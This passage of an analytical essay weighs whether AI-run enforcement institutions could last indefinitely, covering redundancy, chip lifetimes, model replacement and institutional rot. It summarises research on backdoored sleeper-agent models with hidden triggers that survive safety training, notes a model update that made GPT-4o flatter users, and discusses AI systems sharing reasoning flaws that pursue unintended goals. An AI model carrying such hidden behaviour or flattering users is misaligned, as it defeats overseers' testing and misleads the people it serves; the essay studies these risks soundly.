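| 3 | 3 | 103 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 7 | 0.00004 | 100 |

Going from three copies to five makes independent failures 300 times rarer, but total failures fall only from 103 to 100. The institution would gain much more by making the copies different, for instance by running them on different hardware and updating them on different days.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is illustrative. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about that chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse in a century, or roughly one in a million a year. Most of the risk would therefore have to come from updates, design faults and attacks. Their main uncertainty about opponents is whether a hack could cause worldwide damage once power is centralized. Technicians could repair the computers that the CrowdStrike update crashed, so that case provides little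 evidence of how often an update would permanently destroy every copy.

The calculation also depends on the yearly repair. If the institution stops repairing the copies, the chance that at least two of the three are faulty reaches 2.5% after a century and 69% after 1,000 years. A single unrepaired copy would have a 63% chance of being faulty after 1,000 years, so without repair, voting among three copies eventually becomes less reliable than using one.

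In *AGI and Lock-In*, a forum discussion that began in 2022, the economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for a billion years with less than a 1% chance of error. Finnveden's answer was about 25 petabytes. Each of five sites would store every bit five times and take a majority vote every day. He assumed that each site had a 0.1% chance of losing its data each day and could replace it within a day. Under these assumptions, the record would have a better than 99.9% chance of surviving.

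Finnveden pointed out that the scheme needs a functioning civilization to supply electricity and replace hardware. The scheme also assumes that the sites fail independently. If a failure that disabled every site at once had even a one-in-a-billion chance each year, the chance of surviving a billion years would fall to about 37%.

Trammell also wondered whether using 24 of every 25 units of storage for backups would disadvantage a civilization against its rivals. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files would need this much protection, such as the minds of a few decision-makers. That seems right, and it means storage is the part of the problem that takes the fewest resources.

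### What exact copies don't protect

Error correction restores whatever the institution stored, including any mistakes. If the Australian government had protected Robodebt's software with error correction, every copy would have calculated the same false debts.

Mistakes in an AI model can be much harder to see. The program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that a second program, which they had trained to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the second program's strategy and beat a KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. A thousand identical copies of KataGo voting on each move would have had the same weakness. If opponents of an AI enforcer stole a copy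 of it, they could search for such weaknesses in private for years.

The failure could also happen without an attacker. In the forum discussion, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, imagined a civilization whose AI systems all share a flaw in their reasoning. One of them finds an argument that exploits the flaw, and the others find it convincing too. Their votes are all unanimous, but they start pursuing something the founders never intended.

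Finnveden replied that a civilization could be "unreasonably conservative" and give most AI systems narrow jobs, let a few work on technology, and allow none to do anything resembling ethics or philosophy, though he said this seemed like a bad idea. Dai doubted that anyone could separate technological work from philosophy, because using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. He also thought that how much value lock-in would sacrifice was a more important question than whether it was feasible. Few founders would want lock-in if the only workable method sacrificed 99% of the future's potential value.

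Even a perfect record of an institution's rules does not keep the institution working. The laws of Hammurabi, a Babylonian king, have survived on a stone pillar for more than 3,700 years, but no court applies them. Unlike the pillar, a stored AI model can answer questions and act, but somebody has to run it, and the results depend on how they do so.

In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that ran Anthropic's Claude models gave users worse answers. One was a bug in the software that prepares a model's calculations for a particular type of chip. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) gave one model the same request 1,000 times, at a setting that should always produce the same answer, and got 80 different ones. This happened because the arithmetic varied slightly with how many other requests the computer was handling. The researchers fixed the problem by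 rewriting the calculations, which made the model somewhat slower. Without such a fix, whether an AI enforcer penalized someone in a borderline case could depend on how busy its computers were.

### The parts of an enforcement system

An AI system that fines people for breaking a rule has at least six parts, and they age at very different speeds.

| Part | What inertia preserves | What decays | How fast | Who renews it |
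|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | The text and the habits built around it | Their fit with new cases | Years to decades | Legislators, courts or an interpreting AI |
| Model | An exact file | Its knowledge of the world and of people's evasions | Months to years | Whoever trains models |
| Surrounding software | Interfaces that other systems rely on | Certificates, components and security | Weeks to years | Programmers or AI agents |
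| Chips and power | Buildings and grid connections | Chips, cooling equipment and fuel | Years for chips, hours to days without power | Chip makers and power companies |
| Sensors and links to courts and payments | Connections that courts and banks have come to need | Cameras, data formats and cooperation | Years, or a day if a partner disconnects | Many separate organizations |
| Authority and money | Legal powers and budgets that nobody revisits | Revenue, support and obedience | A budget cycle, or overnight in a coup | Rulers, voters and taxpayers |

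The system needs all six parts to work at once. If each had an independent 1% chance a year of failing beyond repair, the system would have about a 6% chance a year of doing so, which is a half-life of between 11 and 12 years.

Chips last longer than many people expect. In 2024 Meta reported on training a large model with 16,384 Nvidia chips over 54 days. Faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times, which gives a yearly rate of

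(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9%

The 9% annual rate probably overstates permanent failures, because training is hard on chips and some of those that failed may have worked again after a repair. But even at that rate, 39% of the chips would still work after ten years and 15% after twenty. An owner with spare chips could run the same model for decades after the factories closed, provided the rest of the equipment lasted.

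Companies write chips off sooner because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. In 2025 Amazon cut the estimated life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years. An enforcer without competitors would have less reason to upgrade.

Cutting off electricity could stop enforcement much sooner than refusing to pay for new chips, which might take decades. A data center with backup generators typically has fuel for a few days at most, so opponents who controlled the electricity supply could stop enforcement within a week.

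The enforcer also needs other organizations to act on its decisions. If it orders a bank to freeze an account, the bank has to accept the message. Inertia can help, because a bank that has built its own checks around the enforcer's data will find it expensive to disconnect. But a bank that only receives orders loses little by ignoring them, apart from any penalty.

Money may be the tightest limit on the most ambitious plans. Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning one human-level AI system to watch each person, though they doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. They give a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for enough chips to match a human brain. Watching one person all year would therefore cost

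$10 × 24 × 365 = $87,600

Watching all eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times world output. They note that the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After a 6-fold fall, the cost would about equal today's world output, and after a 300-fold fall it would be about 2% of it. They also expect AGI to make the world far richer. A global system is therefore out of reach at 2022 prices but could become affordable within decades. A small state that watched only 10,000 suspected dissidents would have paid $876 million a year in 2022.

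### Replacing the model without changing the rule

Companies retire AI models much faster than governments retire tax systems. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and withdrew it from its API 22 months later, in January 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT for October, about six months later.

Users sometimes resist the removal of an AI model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many people complained that it restored the model for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The complaints delayed the removal by six months, a mild form of inertia.

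These retirements are business decisions and have little to do with decay. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. A model's weights can therefore still exist many years after the company stops offering the model.

A regime with its own chips could avoid replacing its model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the regime could take a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. But each copy would start with the same old knowledge, so it would have to learn about new payment methods, slang and tricks for avoiding detection. It would also keep any weakness that opponents had found. Capable opponents would therefore put the regime under pressure to upgrade, and each upgrade could change how the AI applied the rule.

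Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI offered under the same name. The share of sensitive questions that the model answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behavior doesn't show a loss of ability. Their criticism of how people read the results is fair, but if a model enforced rules, a change in its behavior could affect who is penalized even if its abilities stayed the same.

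The models in that study are old, but companies still change their models' behavior by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with them too readily, and began withdrawing it within days. The company's automated tests and its trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

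Small risks add up over many successions. Suppose each new model has a 99% chance of applying the rule as its predecessor did.

| Time between new models | Successions in a century | Chance that the rule survives all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 | 90% |
| 2 years | 50 | 61% |
| 6 months | 200 | 13% |

If the institution adopted a new model every six months, it would go through 200 successions in a century. To have a 90% chance of getting through all of them, it would need the chance of failure at each one to be below about 1 in 1,900.

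Gradual change is a separate danger. If an institution accepts any successor that disagrees with its predecessor in no more than 0.5% of cases, fifty successions could change the outcome in up to 25% of cases. Comparing every successor with the original model, as MacAskill suggests, would limit the difference to 0.5% on the cases in the test. This is probably the best protection available, but it works less well on new kinds of cases, because the original model would need information about the changed world to judge them, and that information might change its judgment.

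Tests can also miss behavior that somebody has hidden. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the hidden behavior. In principle, the trigger could be something testers can't produce. For example, a model could behave normally until someone showed it the two prime factors of a huge number, which are easy to check by multiplying but can be practically impossible to find. To guard against this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a model closely whenever it receives an unprecedented input, and using tools that examine its internal calculations. They think such tools could probably become good enough, but they are not certain.

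Whoever trains the successor model can therefore change the rule without repealing it. Even a treaty with very detailed rules would give one member a lot of control over how they applied if it let that member train the next model.

### When AI systems do the upkeep

AI could largely remove the shortage of skilled maintainers. Naur thought a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up. An institution could store an AI system that understood a program, including what the system had learned while working on it, and restart the system a century later. The institution could also run as many copies as it had chips for, so it would seldom have to postpone a repair for lack of staff.

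The effect on complexity is harder to predict. AI agents could keep reorganizing tangled code at low cost, but cheap programming would also give people less reason to keep rules simple, as with Canada's pay system. An enforcement system could accumulate so many exceptions that no human could tell what it would do, and its owners would then need AI to explain it as well as maintain it.

Shared faults are a more serious problem. Programs written separately can fail on the same inputs, though engineers have long hoped they would fail at different times. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 by having students independently write 27 versions of the same program and running each on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

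Language models show a similar pattern. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one widely used set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

Suppose AI agents make 10,000 changes a year to an enforcement system, and one in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer that misses 5% of harmful changes lets one through every two years. But if the reviewer shares the agents' blind spots and misses half, five get through every year. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spots won't help much.

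The institution could use models from different developers, or keep some human reviewers. Either would reduce shared faults but also give outsiders a chance to interfere with the system. A regime that fears disloyalty more than accidents would probably choose identical, trusted copies and accept the higher risk that all of them fail together.

### The power to stop working

People who maintain a system have power over those who rely on it. During the US government shutdown of January 2019, air traffic controllers worked for weeks without pay. On the 35th day, about ten of them were absent from two control centers, and the FAA briefly halted flights into New York's LaGuardia airport. President Trump agreed to reopen the government the same day. He was under other pressure too, but the absence of a few skilled workers had disrupted air travel within hours.

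Finnveden and colleagues note that some coups and revolutions succeed because soldiers or other essential supporters take part or decline to intervene. If loyal AI systems did those jobs, governments could not be overthrown this way, and a ruler who didn't need people to maintain the systems would have less reason to listen to them. If the systems enforced a ban on engineered plagues, many people would welcome this, since no group of disgruntled technicians could lift the ban. But if they kept a dictator in power, the population would have lost one of its few peaceful ways to resist.

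Automating software maintenance would not eliminate this power as long as humans still controlled other parts of the system. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs to print the finest circuits. Either company could refuse to supply a regime. Air traffic controllers can stop flights in a day, but this refusal would take years to have much effect, because most existing chips would keep working.

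Replacing human maintainers with AI agents would give more power to the people who can approve changes to the model. A system with 2,000 human maintainers has many people who might refuse an order or expose a secret. If AI agents did that work and five officials held the digital keys for approving updates, any group of them with enough keys could change whom the system punishes. Rulers would need fewer loyal people, but each betrayal could do far more damage.

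The argument for near-permanence avoids these problems by assuming that AI can do every job, including mining metals, making chips and guarding power stations. Nobody has built anything close to this. Until somebody does, an AI-enforced arrangement will depend on people who can withhold something it needs.

### Whether the institution itself would rot

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that even a fully automated institution would last. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) he points out that firms, cities and nations are already roughly immortal, yet their values often change a great deal. He writes that software is also immortal but "consistently rots".

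Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* extends the comparison to world government. The parts of a large software system become more interdependent as people change it, and its owners almost always end up discarding it and writing a new one. Legal systems also grow more complex and harder to change. Hanson asks whether a world government would behave like these systems or like an open industry, where new firms replace the ones that stagnate. A world government would have no rivals to replace it.

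The software comparison is weaker evidence against lasting AI-run enforcement than it seems, because owners who discard old code usually keep the service and the rules it carried out. An AI-run institution could rewrite its own programs in the same way. Hanson himself mentions that the emperor Justinian had Roman law restructured and simplified, and that Napoleon later adapted it. This example also shows that a body of rules can outlive the state that enforced it.

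Evidence about institutions is more relevant, but it is mixed. Hanson cites research finding that a firm's chance of dying doesn't seem to depend on its age, although older firms grow more slowly. He later added a 2023 study of hundreds of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then leveled off. Fragile states tend to end first, which lowers the average risk among those that remain, so the rise suggests that many of these states really did become more fragile. But foreign invasion, disputed successions and rebellion ended many premodern states, and loyal AI systems and world dominance would supposedly remove these causes.

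In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a different objection, that writers on the far future neglect how markets and democracies correct their course. Marx saw wealth concentrating in early industrial societies and predicted a crisis, but trade, invention and the welfare state changed the outcome. Standard Oil had an enormous early lead, yet it doesn't dominate the world's oil markets today. An owner who hoards a resource gives everyone else a reason to invent a substitute. By the same reasoning, an arrangement that depended on controlling the best chips or models would reward anyone who found a way around them.

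This objection assumes that people remain free to invent and sell substitutes, and that voters can break up a monopoly. A dominant institution could ban rival AI systems, and Finnveden and colleagues expect it might have to. The objection is much stronger for the years before anyone has that much power. During those years, a state that froze its models to keep them loyal, or spent heavily on checking each successor, would still be competing with states that did neither.
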